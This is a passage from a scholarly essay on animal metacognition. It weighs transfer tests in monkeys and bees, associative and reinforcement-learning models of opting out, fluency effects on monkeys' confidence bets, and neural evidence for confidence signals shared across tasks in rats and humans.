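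In the final versions of the perceptual tasks, the hardest trials always showed four identical shapes. A monkey that had learned to decline when no shape stood out could have used this rule for size, brightness, arc length and rotation without consulting its own uncertainty.

The memory test removed that cue by showing the same four clip-art images on every trial. Difficulty depended on how long the monkey had to remember which image it had seen, from a fifth of a second to 48 seconds. Opting out followed difficulty more closely here than in any of the perceptual transfers. This is Brown's best evidence for a signal that covers both perception and memory.

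Some of the monkeys' earlier experience weakens the experiment. Six of the original twelve had taken part in Templer and Hampton's study, so they had already declined memory tests, although on a manual apparatus instead of a touchscreen. Brown doesn't say how many of those six were among the seven that took this test, but for any that were, memory was not a new domain for opting out.

The length of the delay was also a public cue, and the monkeys had spent more than twenty sessions learning how often long delays led to food. Brown replies that delays had played no part in the earlier tasks, so the monkeys could not have learned a habit about delays there. That answers the worry about old habits, but the monkeys might have learned from the memory task itself to expect less food after a long delay. Comparing accuracy on chosen and compulsory tests with the same delay would help to check this,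 but Brown compared it only across all delays together, and even then the difference fell just short of significance.

In the last transfer, the monkeys had to choose whether to take the memory test before they saw it. How often they opted out still varied with the delay, but the difference between the longest and shortest delays was no longer significant. Brown suggests that the new timing may have confused the monkeys, or that seeing the images may previously have helped them judge whether they would succeed, because the right image looked familiar.

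A more recent experiment with six monkeys bears on the second explanation, although it was not a transfer test. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, compared choosing before a memory test with choosing while the test images were visible but dimmed. Sometimes the images came from a set of 12,000, so a picture seen a moment ago would look more familiar than the others. At other times the same four images came up on every trial, so all of them were familiar and the monkey had to keep the latest one in mind.

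With the large set, the monkeys gained more from being able to accept or decline a test when they could see it. In Nasrini and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a right answer were about twice as high on accepted tests as on compulsory ones when the images were visible, and about one and a half times as high when they were not. With four full-colour images, the odds were 1.4 and 1.3 times as high, and the difference was not significant. The evidence for the difference with the large set is not very strong, since an earlier, less sensitive analysis of the same data did not detect it.

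Brown's monkeys always saw the same four images. If the results of Nasrini and colleagues apply to them, seeing the test would have helped them little, and the unfamiliar timing better explains their weaker performance.

### Two explanations for the slow start

If the monkeys really did get better at transferring, they may have had a private signal of uncertainty from the beginning and only gradually come to use it. Or they may have had no general signal at first and acquired one through practice on several tasks.

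Varied experience can teach a child to connect a word with a feeling she already has, or it can give her a new concept. A child who hears the word "tired" only at bedtime may connect it with pyjamas and the dark. Once she has also heard it on long walks and in the back of a car, she connects it with a feeling she had all along. But a child who learns to count apples, then stairs, then her fingers may have no concept of number separate from these objects until she has practised on several kinds.

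Brown suggests that uncertainty became noticeable once several tasks had it in common, which resembles the first example. She also mentions that the opt-out may have startled the monkeys when it appeared in a new context, and that the surprise may have worn off. In this explanation too, the signal is present from the start, but something else prevents the animal from using it. The very high rate of opting out in the first transfer fits this explanation reasonably well.

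There is some evidence that macaques respond to their own ignorance without training. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* describes an experiment in which 120 monkeys each watched a person apparently hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw where the food went tended to search there, while those whose view was blocked tended to look first in a central spot from which they could check both hiding places. Each monkey made only one decision, so it could not have learned this during the experiment. However, Brown offers another explanation for the results of tube tests. The sight of food may make a monkey too eager to reach for it to look around first, and a monkey that has not seen food has no such urge.

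Ordinary learning gives one reason to favour the second explanation. Harlow's monkeys learned new discriminations faster the more problems they had already solved, and it would be odd to say that they had the ability to solve problems quickly from the start. Brown similarly suggests that the meaning of the opt-out may have "shifted and evolved" as monkeys applied it more widely. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* also reports that how efficiently four macaques judged their accuracy in perception did not correlate with how efficiently they did so in memory. If both judgements relied on a single ready-made signal, some correlation would be likely.

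The transfer to the memory test rules out one version of the second explanation. If practice had taught the monkeys only to decline when nothing on the screen stood out, they should have done worse on the memory test, because its four images were always different. But practice could have taught them something more abstract, such as a general sensitivity to low chances of reward, which would have carried over.

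Researchers could train one group of monkeys on a single task and another on several, with the same number of sessions, and then test both on rotation. This would show whether variety matters or whether the monkeys merely need time with the button. It would not decide between the two explanations, because variety should help under either one. It could weaken the link between the opt-out and particular stimuli, letting an existing signal control when the monkeys opt out, or it could create the signal. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to test for the signal before the monkeys can transfer, using a measure other than the opt-out, such as another response or brain recordings.

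### What a demand for immediate transfer would mean

If the signal was there all along, requiring immediate transfer gives the wrong result for Brown's monkeys. An experimenter who stopped after the brightness test would have concluded that the group lacked metacognition, but would have concluded the opposite after testing the same animals on rotation, even though their capacity for self-evaluation had not changed.

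A defender of the criterion can reply that it concerns the signal, and that the brightness test did not give the monkeys a fair chance to show that signal. This is plausible given how many trials they declined. But the defender then has to state in advance how many unfamiliar tasks an animal may fail before the failures count. Otherwise any failure could be attributed to confusion, and no result would count against metacognition.

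Animals also often fail to transfer what they have learned between tasks that don't involve self-evaluation. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* mentions a capuchin monkey that had solved a problem involving a trap but failed when the experimenters rotated the trap 180 degrees. Four species of great ape could not apply what they had learned from one trap problem to another that worked in a similar way. Animals often fail to see that two tasks are alike, so a monkey may know that it is uncertain and still not see that the thumbs-down symbol is as useful for judging brightness as it was for judging size.

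If practice created the general signal, the criterion fares better at first, because the monkeys lacked the signal when they failed with brightness and had it by the time they succeeded with rotation. But training could then produce metacognition, and "without further training" would apply only to the last task. If one monkey passed the rotation test after practising on size alone, and another passed it after practising on size, brightness and arc length, treating their results as equivalent would ignore the difference in their training.

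What the practice tasks had in common would also matter more. Three tasks in which the hardest displays consist of identical shapes could teach a monkey a general rule about displays, and it would then succeed on the fourth at once. For this reason, the memory test is more informative than the rotation test, even though it came later, when the monkeys had more experience. A criterion suited to this second explanation would depend more on how different the new task is from everything the animal has practised than on whether the animal succeeds in the first session or the second.

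A group result can hide differences between individual animals. Brown describes some of her monkeys as transferring immediately to the brightness task, while two declined every trial. The four that never learned to opt out sensibly on the size task did not take a transfer test. To use the criterion to identify which animals have metacognition, researchers would have to apply it to each monkey separately, with enough trials in the first session to judge each one. But more trials also give each monkey more opportunity to learn during the test.

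### Honey bees

Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, gave honey bees a similar test. According to Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*, the bees flew into an apparatus with two chambers and had to learn a rule that linked combinations of shapes to nectar. They got sweet nectar for a correct choice and a bitter solution for a wrong one, but they could also leave without choosing.

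The bees opted out more often when the choice was difficult, which raised their proportion of successful trials. They also opted out in a novel task. Perry and Barron had presented some of these findings a year earlier in *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), where they reported that only a subset of the bees behaved this way. Those bees also took longer to opt out of the more difficult trials.

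In 2012 Perry and Barron concluded that some bees have basic metacognitive ability. In the 2013 paper they were more cautious. They discussed whether the bees assessed their uncertainty or whether associative mechanisms could explain the results, and did not treat the successful transfer as settling the question. A 2025 review, *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions*, lists the experiment under the ability to shift between rules.

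People who treat transfer only as necessary for metacognition, or as evidence of it, can accept this result and still doubt that bees evaluate themselves. But those who consider transfer sufficient must either conclude that some bees do or explain what the test lacked.

Two objections to the bee evidence apply equally to some of the evidence from monkeys. The bees could leave at the same time as they could make either choice, so a bee that found neither attractive might have left by default. They also took a long time to opt out of difficult trials, so they could have used their own slowness as a cue. Similarly, Brown's opt-out was on the screen together with the answers in every transfer but the last, and the monkeys of Kornell and colleagues could have used their own slowness when they bet.

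A better objection is that the bee experiment did not really test transfer, because the bees may not have had to learn the response. The thumbs-down meant nothing to Brown's monkeys until she trained them to use it, so when they used it sensibly in a new task, they must have carried over something from the old one. But a bee probably needs no training to leave a place that offers nothing attractive. It may have left the second task for the same reason as the first, without carrying over anything it had learned.

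Washburn and colleagues concluded from immediate transfer in four macaques that monkeys "know when they do not know". Anyone who accepts this conclusion for macaques but rejects it for bees should point to a difference of this kind between the experiments. The small size of a bee's brain is not a sufficient reason, because the criterion was supposed to replace such judgments with a test of behaviour. Experimenters could run a better test that avoids the objection about leaving. They could train bees to opt out by landing on a coloured disc, which has no such meaning for an untrained bee, and then offer the disc in a new task.

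## Learning models that compete with the metacognitive reading

A bee may leave a place simply because nothing there attracts it. Two learning models make this idea precise enough to apply to rats and monkeys. In both, the animal opts out when no answer attracts it more than opting out does, and it never estimates its chance of being right.

### Response strengths and a constant opt-out

J. David Smith and colleagues, who had run many of the best-known experiments with dolphins and monkeys, published the first model in 2008 to test the strength of their own field's evidence. Crystal and Foote discuss it in *Metacognition in Animals* alongside their own experiment on rats. A rat heard a sound lasting between two and eight seconds, then could either take a test or decline it and receive three pellets. In the test, it had to press one lever if the sound was short and another if it was long.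 A right answer earned six pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. Rats declined more tests when the sound was close to the middle of the range.

The model numbers the durations from 1 (shortest) to 71 (longest). It assumes that the rat has learned most firmly what to do at the two ends, and that the strength of each answer falls exponentially with distance from its own end:

strength of "short" = e^(−k(d − 1))

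strength of "long" = e^(−k(71 − d))

d is how long the sound seems to the rat, and k sets how quickly the strength fades. The opt-out has a constant strength c, because it earns the same reward whatever the sound. The rat makes whichever response is strongest.

To see whether this could imitate metacognition, Smith and colleagues simulated an observer that declines everything between two thresholds, at levels 23 and 49. They then searched for values of k and c that would make the response-strength model behave the same way. With k = 0.098 and c = 0.110, the two simulations differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

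With these values, a sound at level 10 gives "short" a strength of 0.41, above the opt-out's 0.11, so the rat answers. At level 30, "short" has a strength of 0.06 and "long" 0.02, so the rat opts out. It opts out whenever a sound seems to lie between levels 24 and 48.

The model also explains why animals are more accurate on tests they choose than on tests they can't decline. Hearing is imprecise, so the same sound can seem longer on one trial than on another. Suppose a sound at level 30, which counts as short, seems like level 20 on half the trials and level 40 on the other half. When it seems like level 20, "short" has a strength of 0.16 and the rat answers correctly. When it seems like level 40, the rat opts out if it can. Otherwise it answers incorrectly, because "long" is slightly stronger than "short". The rat is therefore right on every test it chooses but only half of the compulsory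 ones, although the sound is always the same.

Researchers had treated this advantage as strong evidence that an animal knew how well it had perceived or remembered something. In the model, the rat needs only its impression of the sound to show it, so the accuracy comparisons in Brown's experiments are weaker evidence of self-evaluation.

Crystal and Foote extend the model to memory. They replace distance from the trained sounds with the fading of a memory trace, so the matching response weakens with delay while the strength of the opt-out response stays constant. In the model, animals therefore opt out more often after longer delays. The model also accounts for a result from Hampton's 2001 experiment, in which monkeys declined the test when he had shown them no picture to remember. The last picture they had seen came from the previous trial, and its trace would have been very weak by then.

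Crystal and Foote hold that metacognition requires a second representation that operates on the first, but here a single memory trace can control both the matching response and the opt-out. They put the burden of proof on anyone who claims more, citing Morgan's canon, a principle in comparative psychology that favours the simplest psychological process that can explain a behaviour. The canon is a reasonable way to choose between two explanations that fit equally well, but it does not show that the simpler one is true.

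### Learning the values from rewards

The 2008 model takes the response strengths as given, while a reinforcement-learning model also explains how an animal acquires them. In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, Le Pelley (2012) argues that simple reinforcement learning can explain why monkeys avoid the most difficult trials.

In the simplest version of such a model, the animal keeps a value for each response in each situation. After each trial, it moves the value of the response it made part of the way towards the reward it received:

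V_new = V_old + α(R − V_old)

V is the reward the animal expects, R is the reward it gets, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Researchers have long used rules of this kind to study animal learning. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter, uses simple reinforcement-learning algorithms to explain how animals come to expect rewards and punishments. Miller and Shettleworth (2013) adapt an older rule of the same type to model how animals learn which corner of an arena to go to.

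The invented animal from earlier must touch the longest of four lines, and it gets two pellets for a right answer and one for opting out. In this example, α is 0.2 and every value starts at one pellet. The animal first practises without the opt-out button, so it has to answer.

| Practice trial | Result at 1 mm | Value of answering at 1 mm | Result at 9 mm | Value of answering at 9 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
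| Start | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.80 | Right | 1.20 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.64 | Right | 1.36 |
| 3 | Right | 0.91 | Right | 1.49 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.73 | Right | 1.59 |

On the third trial at 1 mm, for example, the animal expected 0.64 pellets and got two, so the value rose by 0.2 × (2 − 0.64), or 0.27. Opting out always earns one pellet, so its value stays at 1.00. After four practice trials at each difficulty, an animal that picks the response with the highest value will already opt out at 1 mm and answer at 9 mm.

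With more practice, the value of answering settles around two pellets times the success rate. If the animal is right on 30%, 40%, 80% and 90% of trials at 1, 3, 6 and 9 mm, the values approach 0.6, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.8 pellets. The animal then opts out at 1 and 3 mm and answers at 6 and 9 mm, as if someone had given it a rule to opt out below 5 mm.

### What happens when the stimuli change

Now suppose the animal has to find the brightest square. The values it learned for answering apply only to displays of lines. The response-strength model has the same problem, because the animal has not yet learned what to do at either end of the brightness scale. If the opt-out keeps its old strength, the animal should opt out on every trial. If the opt-out loses its strength too, the animal has no reason to prefer it on any particular trial. Neither model predicts that the animal will opt out selectively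 on hard displays, so if it did this from the start, that would count heavily against both.

But many transfer tests don't put an animal in this position. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys, like Brown's, practised a new task before they could bet on it or decline it. Suppose practice gives answering a strength of 0.60 on easy brightness displays and 0.05 on the hardest, and the opt-out keeps a strength of 0.11 from the old task. As soon as the opt-out button appears, the monkey will answer the easy trials and decline the hardest ones. It will pass the transfer test without having learned when to opt out of brightness trials.

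Crystal (2019) recalls that he and Foote had planned transfer tests for their rats at a time when the prospects for demonstrating metacognition looked good. He writes that non-metacognitive models have since undermined those prospects.

Brown's results do not clearly support this explanation of transfer. Her monkeys had practised the brightness task, so the explanation predicts that as a group they would succeed in the first session with the button, and they did not. A defender of the model could suppose that the opt-out had become too attractive. With a strength of 0.70 instead of 0.11, the animal would decline every trial, as two of her monkeys did. But if researchers can choose the opt-out's strength after seeing the data, the model can fit success and failure equally well, so they would need to estimate the strength beforehand, perhaps from how often each monkey opted out of the easiest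 trials in the old task.

The constant opt-out might also explain the experiment by Washburn and colleagues, in which monkeys chose the "uncertain" symbol more often on the first trial with a new pair of objects. On that trial, the monkey has not yet learned to choose either object, so even a weak tendency to choose the symbol could be the strongest. Once the monkey learns which object is rewarded, its tendency to choose that object grows.

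### Delayed feedback and unrewarded opt-outs

In a 2006 experiment, Smith and his colleagues had monkeys judge the density of dots and delayed feedback until after every four trials, when all the rewards came before the time-outs. Crystal and Foote reply that the monkeys still judged easy densities more accurately than hard ones, so they must have had response strengths that fell towards the middle of the range. The monkeys made all their responses with a joystick and moved it down to a question mark to opt out. Earlier experiments had rewarded them for moving it down, which could have left a weak, constant tendency to do so. That tendency would be stronger than the other responses near the middle. Only one of the monkeys opted out most often near the middle, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

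Le Pelley's paper concerns the later experiment by Couchman and colleagues, which also deferred feedback. Reinforcement learning could produce selective opting out in that experiment if the monkeys had learned from immediate feedback on easy displays. This learning would carry over strongly to similar displays but only weakly to the hard ones in between. The opt-out would therefore be relatively attractive on hard displays, even though the monkeys had never connected a reward or a time-out with any particular one.

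Other experimenters removed the reward for opting out. Beran and colleagues had two monkeys judge whether a display contained more or fewer dots than a central number. An error led to a 20-second time-out, while opting out just ended the trial. Crystal and Foote simulated this task and found that food per minute was highest when the opt-out had an intermediate strength.

Opting out can increase the food a monkey gets even if the opt-out itself brings none, and the animal could learn to use it for that reason. Suppose each trial takes four seconds, half the trials are so easy that the monkey is always right, and on the other half it can only guess. If it never opts out, it earns an average of 1.5 pellets for every two trials, which take eight seconds plus an average of ten seconds of time-out for errors. That is five pellets a minute. If it opts out of all the hard trials, it earns one pellet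 every eight seconds, or 7.5 a minute.

One result of the 2006 experiment is hard to explain with a model based on past errors. The monkey whose opt-outs peaked near the middle densities opted out equally often at levels 12 and 20. When it answered, it was right 92% of the time at level 12 but only 22% at level 20. If it had been avoiding displays that had often led to time-outs, it should have opted out far more at level 20.

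The explanation is probably that this monkey switched from one answer to the other at about level 16, although the true boundary between sparse and dense was at level 21. Levels 12 and 20 are equally far from 16, so the two answers would have been about as closely matched at one level as at the other. The result is what one would expect of an animal that responds to conflict between its answers.

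Smith, Beran and colleagues argue in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) that associative mechanisms explain some important results poorly. According to Subias and colleagues, researchers now broadly agree that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain the behaviour. Basile and Hampton accept much of the criticism of associative models but doubt that the alternative Smith's group proposes helps to specify a mechanism.

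Some of the disagreement is about what counts as associative. In a later exchange with Smith's group, Le Pelley defined associative learning in terms of an animal's state and its response. If the state can be internal, such as conflict between two answers, an animal could learn through ordinary reinforcement to opt out when it is in that state. This learning would be associative and would also transfer to any task that produced the same state.

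### Conflict between responses

When two answers are almost equally attractive, an animal tends to take longer to choose and may start towards one before turning to the other. Slowness and wavering are therefore often outward effects of the same conflict. An animal could learn to opt out in response to the conflict, the slowness or the wavering, none of which is tied to particular stimuli.

A hypothetical agent has learned on a density task to opt out whenever the strengths of its two answers differ by less than 0.2. It then practises a memory task without the opt-out. In that task it sees a picture, waits, and has to choose the same picture from a pair. In both tasks, a right answer earns five pellets, a wrong one earns none and opting out earns three, so opting out earns more on average when the chance of being right is below 60%. If this chance is 50% plus half the difference in strength,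 a difference of 0.2 corresponds to exactly 60%.

| Task | Trial | Strengths of the two answers | Difference | Correct if it answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Far from the boundary | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 | 90% | Answers |
| Density | Closer to the boundary | 0.65 and 0.25 | 0.40 | 70% | Answers |
| Density | Next to the boundary | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.10 | 55% | Opts out |
| Memory | 2-second delay | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.70 | 85% | Answers |
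| Memory | 20-second delay | 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 65% | Answers |
| Memory | 60-second delay | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 55% | Opts out |

With 100 trials of each kind, opting out raises the agent's expected earnings from 1,075 to 1,100 pellets on the density task, and from 1,025 to 1,050 on the memory task, where it has never had the button before. The agent is also more accurate on the trials it answers than it would be if it answered every trial (80% against 72% for density, and 75% against 68% for memory). It would pass a transfer test from perception to memory in its first session.

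The rule depends on the difference in strength between the two answers, not on whether the stimuli are dots or pictures. It treats two fairly strong answers next to the density boundary the same way as two weak ones after a long delay, because the difference is 0.10 in both cases. A stimulus-bound association could not do this, and a transfer test cannot distinguish an agent using this rule from one that estimates its chance of success. This leaves open whether a conflict signal is itself about the agent.

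The two signals could lead to different choices if response strengths depend on the size of the reward. Suppose the experimenter halves all the payments in the memory task, and the strengths eventually halve as well. After a 20-second delay, the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so the agent starts opting out. It would still be right on 65% of these trials, and opting out is still the better choice only when accuracy is below 60%. An agent that estimated its chance of success would therefore go on answering. Halving the payments after a successful transfer would help to show which kind of signal had transferred.

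### A fluency illusion in monkeys

Fluency, the ease with which someone perceives a stimulus or brings an answer to mind, is another cue that remains available when the task changes. Things that are easy to see are often easier to remember, so fluency is a useful guide to success, but it can mislead. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether they would remember words. They were more confident about words in large print but remembered them no better.

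In 2017, Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon looked for a similar illusion in monkeys. A monkey saw a line drawing and then had to pick it out from four drawings. In some sessions it bet on its success right after seeing the drawing, and in others after answering. The high and low bets had the same stakes as in the experiment by Kornell and colleagues.

During training, the drawings were dark grey. The experimenters then made half of them black on a white background, which is easy to see, and half light grey on white, which is harder to see. The monkeys were equally accurate with both, but they bet high slightly more often on the black drawings, even after the experimenters controlled for accuracy.

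Ferrigno and colleagues later examined other features of the drawings, using only trials on which the monkeys had answered correctly. The table shows coefficients from logistic regressions that controlled for response time, all with p-values below .001. A positive coefficient means that the monkeys bet high more often as the feature increased.

| Feature | Bets before the test | Bets after the answer |
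|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the drawing | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| How much it differed from the other drawings in the set | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Similarity to the three wrong drawings | Not yet visible | −0.16 |

With a coefficient of 0.17, the odds of a high bet rise by about 19% for each one-unit increase in the feature. The monkeys were also more accurate with complex and unusual drawings, so betting high on these would usually have benefited them. Because the analysis controlled for response time, a habit of betting low after slow answers does not explain these results.

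Ferrigno and colleagues think the contrast experiment is strong evidence that monkeys' confidence is not just associative learning, since relying on contrast made the monkeys' bets less accurate and lost them rewards. This conclusion seems too strong. An animal that learns from rewards may keep an unhelpful habit for some time, especially if it loses few rewards by doing so. Black drawings may also have looked more like the dark grey training drawings to the monkeys than light grey ones did. If so, a learned tendency to bet high would carry over more strongly to the black drawings, as the response-strength model predicts for stimuli closer to the training stimuli. The experiment is better evidence for an effect of fluency on monkeys' bets than against an effect of learning.

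A monkey that relied on fluency could pass transfer tests in many tasks if easily perceived stimuli also led to more correct answers in each. Experimenters could check for this by varying the contrast of the stimuli in the new task without changing its difficulty. If the monkey's bets followed the contrast, reliance on fluency would be at least part of what had transferred. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that people rely on such cues and can also monitor themselves directly, so the illusion does not show that monkeys lack direct access to their memories.

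### What choosing before the test removes

A monkey that chooses early can't use its hesitation over the answer or how similar the options look as cues. Because similarity is unavailable then, Ferrigno and colleagues could examine it only for bets made after the answer. Other cues are available when the monkey makes the early choice.

| Cue | Choice during the test | Bet after the answer | Choice before the test |
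|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | Partly available | Available | Removed |
| Wavering between the options | Available | Available | Removed |
| Conflict between movements towards the options | Available | Available if it leaves a trace | Removed |
| Similarity of the options on the screen | Available | Available | Removed |
| Ease of seeing the picture to be remembered | Available | Available | Remains |
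| Length of the delay | Available | Available | Remains |
| Strength of the memory | Available | Available | Remains |

Conflict can also arise between memories. In Hampton's 2001 experiment, each day's tests used the same four pictures. A monkey familiar with the set might remember two of them about equally well and be unsure which it had seen last. It could experience this conflict before the test, when it could not yet prepare competing movements because it did not know where on the screen the pictures would appear.

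In a perceptual task, choosing early may remove much less of the information that the response-strength model requires. Crystal and Foote's rats had already heard the sound when they accepted or declined the test, so they had all of that information.

Hampton (2019) suggests that the presence or absence of a memory may be one of the few things an animal can monitor during the delay in a memory test. An experimenter can keep the delay constant and make the pictures equally easy to see, so that a monkey can't use either to tell which trials are likely to go well. If the monkey still declines the trials it would have got wrong, the strength of its memory is the most likely explanation. But Crystal and Foote's model of memory is also based on memory strength, so it predicts the same choices.

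## Neural and human evidence for a common confidence format

A monkey that declines the trials it would probably get wrong in two tasks may be using one signal or two, and its behaviour often can't show which. Brain activity allows a more direct comparison. The argument that self-evaluation must generalize requires a signal whose format isn't specific to either task. If confidence has such a format in the brain, the activity that accompanies high confidence should be similar in a perceptual task and a memory task.

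### Training a decoder on one task and testing it on another

Researchers look for this resemblance with a decoder, a program that learns to sort patterns of brain activity into categories. A brain scanner gives one activity value for each voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres across. The decoder receives patterns recorded during high and low confidence and finds the voxel weights that best separate them. Researchers then test it on patterns it has not seen. With two equally common categories, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

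Success on new trials of the same task shows only that an area carries information about confidence in that task. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that shortly before monkeys reported a judgment about the motion of dots, neurons in their parietal cortex carried information about whether the judgment was right. This doesn't tell us whether the same neurons would do so when a monkey judged its memory of a picture.

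Cross-task decoding checks for a common confidence format by training a decoder on one task and testing it on another. The table gives invented activity values for a brain area whose confidence format differs between tasks.

| Task | Confidence | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C | Voxel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | High | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Perception | Low | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Memory | High | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
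| Memory | Low | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

A decoder trained on the perceptual task would learn to label confidence "high" when voxel A is more active than voxel B. It would always classify confidence correctly in that task but would perform at chance in the memory task, where A and B are equally active. If high confidence in memory also raised activity in A and lowered it in B, the decoder would succeed in both tasks. The average activity of the four voxels is 5 in every row, so it can't be used to distinguish high from low confidence in either task.

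A decoder's success across tasks shows that whatever separates high from low confidence takes a similar form in both tasks, but not what that shared pattern represents. Someone who is probably right can expect a reward, or at least satisfaction, and someone who is unsure may become more alert, so a decoder could succeed in both tasks by picking up expected reward or arousal. In *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues call it "spurious domain generality" when something like arousal, attention or mood affects performance and confidence in several tasks and so makes separate forms of metacognition look like one.

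Cross-task decoding also differs from a transfer test. The subjects have usually practised both tasks and know how to express confidence in each, so only the decoder is being tested on a new task.

### Smell, hearing and waiting in rats

A voxel contains many neurons, so two separate groups of neurons side by side could produce the same pattern on a scan. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, avoided this problem by recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes. The rats made choices based on smells or sounds, and how long they then waited for a reward served as a measure of their confidence.

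Masset and colleagues compared the neurons' activity with a distinctive prediction of a statistical definition of confidence. Suppose noise distorts a rat's impression of a sound, and the rat's confidence grows with the distance between this impression and the boundary between the two answers. The table gives the average distance, in standard deviations of the noise, for a hard sound that is actually 0.5 from the boundary and an easy one that is actually 2 from it.

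| Choice | Hard sound | Easy sound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 |

As the sounds get easier, confidence should rise for correct choices and fall for wrong ones. A rat gets an easy sound wrong only when noise pushes its impression across the boundary, usually only just. A neuron that responded only to the sound's difficulty would not show this difference between correct and wrong choices.

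Masset and colleagues report that single neurons encoded statistical confidence whether the rat had chosen by smell or by hearing. Their activity also predicted how long the rat would wait on that trial and how it would adjust its later choices. Masset and colleagues consider this kind of abstraction necessary for a confidence signal to support metacognition, a view close to the constitutive reading.

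Smell and hearing are both forms of perception, so the experiment does not test whether memory shares the format. Rats also have to learn both tasks before researchers can record their confidence, and that practice could have produced the common format. In a conference abstract, *Rats employ a task general strategy to report calibrated confidence during learning*, Christensen, Ott and colleagues (2022) claim that rats can already judge their chances well while learning new associations. If fuller evidence confirms this, long practice will be a less likely explanation.

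Expected reward is a more serious alternative. In Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), Adam Kepecs, a co-author of the rat study, asks how one can know that a neuron signals confidence and not value. He proposes deriving precise predictions from a mathematical model of choice and seeing which neurons match them. But if every correct answer earns the same reward, expected reward rises and falls exactly with confidence, so the model's predictions fit both.

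The rats' adjustments to later choices fit expected reward rather well. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* describes rats that did randomly mixed smell and sound trials. The difficulty of one choice affected the next even when the two used different senses (p = .008 from sound to smell and p = .01 from smell to sound). Simple reinforcement learning can explain this, because a reward changes an action's value more when the rat expected less. The paper concludes that the adjustment is mainly to the values of actions. A neuron that carried expected reward could therefore predict both behaviours, since the rat should wait longer for a likelier reward and learn less from getting it.

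Experimenters can separate confidence from expected reward, as they can from response conflict, here by varying the size of the reward. The rats in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision...* did a task that combined perceptual decisions with decisions about value. Their orbitofrontal neurons fell into distinct groups, each matching one variable in a model of choice, such as confidence. This is some evidence that rats have neurons specifically for confidence, though it would be stronger if the same neurons represented confidence in both smell and hearing tasks. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* reports that the human orbitofrontal cortex combines value and confidence in a single code.

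Rats seem to need whatever quantity the orbitofrontal cortex carries. TIME's *confidence in the brain* describes an experiment in which researchers shut off orbitofrontal neurons in rats that chose by smell. Afterward, how long the rats were willing to wait no longer predicted whether they had chosen correctly.

### General and task-specific patterns in people

Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, compared perception with memory by scanning 30 people and analysing the data from 24. In the perceptual task, participants judged which of two items was brighter. In the memory task, they studied nine items and then repeatedly judged which of two items they had studied. Both tasks used words and abstract shapes, so the materials could not explain a difference between the tasks. Average accuracy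 was also similar, at 77% for perception and 78% for memory.

On half the trials, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On the other half, they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted. This control was necessary because participants used two fingers for the low ratings and two others for the high ones, so a decoder might have succeeded in both tasks by detecting finger movements rather than confidence.

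The decoder had to distinguish ratings of 1 or 2 from ratings of 3 or 4. Because Morales and colleagues tested four areas, they required a p-value below .0125 in each.

| Area | Trained on one task, tested on the other | Trained and tested on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal cortex | Above chance (p = .010) | Not reliable (p = .025) |
| Precuneus, at the back of the brain near the midline | Above chance (p = .0001) | Not reliable (p = .17) |
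| Left rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front | Not reliable (p = .19) | Not reliable (p = .32) |
| Right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex | Not reliable (p = .34) | Above chance (62% accurate, p = .001) |

The confidence decoder generalized between perception and memory in the medial frontal cortex and the precuneus, but worked only within a task in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex. Morales and colleagues conclude that general and task-specific confidence signals coexist.

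The results for the first two areas are a little odd, because a pattern shared by both tasks should also be decodable within each. The most likely reason is that the decoder was trained on only four patterns in the within-task analysis, instead of six. The task-specific result is harder to attribute to a lack of data, because the decoder succeeded with four patterns from the same task and failed with six from the other, a significant difference in accuracy (p = .028). When Morales and colleagues searched the whole brain, excluding areas where button presses could be decoded, they again found patterns shared between tasks, including in the medial frontal cortex and the precuneus.

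On trials where participants gave no confidence rating, a decoder trained on confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones in the medial frontal cortex (p = .027) but not in the precuneus (p = .65), although these tests were not corrected for the number of areas. The medial frontal signal therefore seems to track accuracy even when nobody asks for a rating. The precuneus signal may be related more to the confidence people report than to how well they perform.

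General signals also appeared in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, areas that other studies have linked to reward. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate confidence in these areas from the expected value of being correct.

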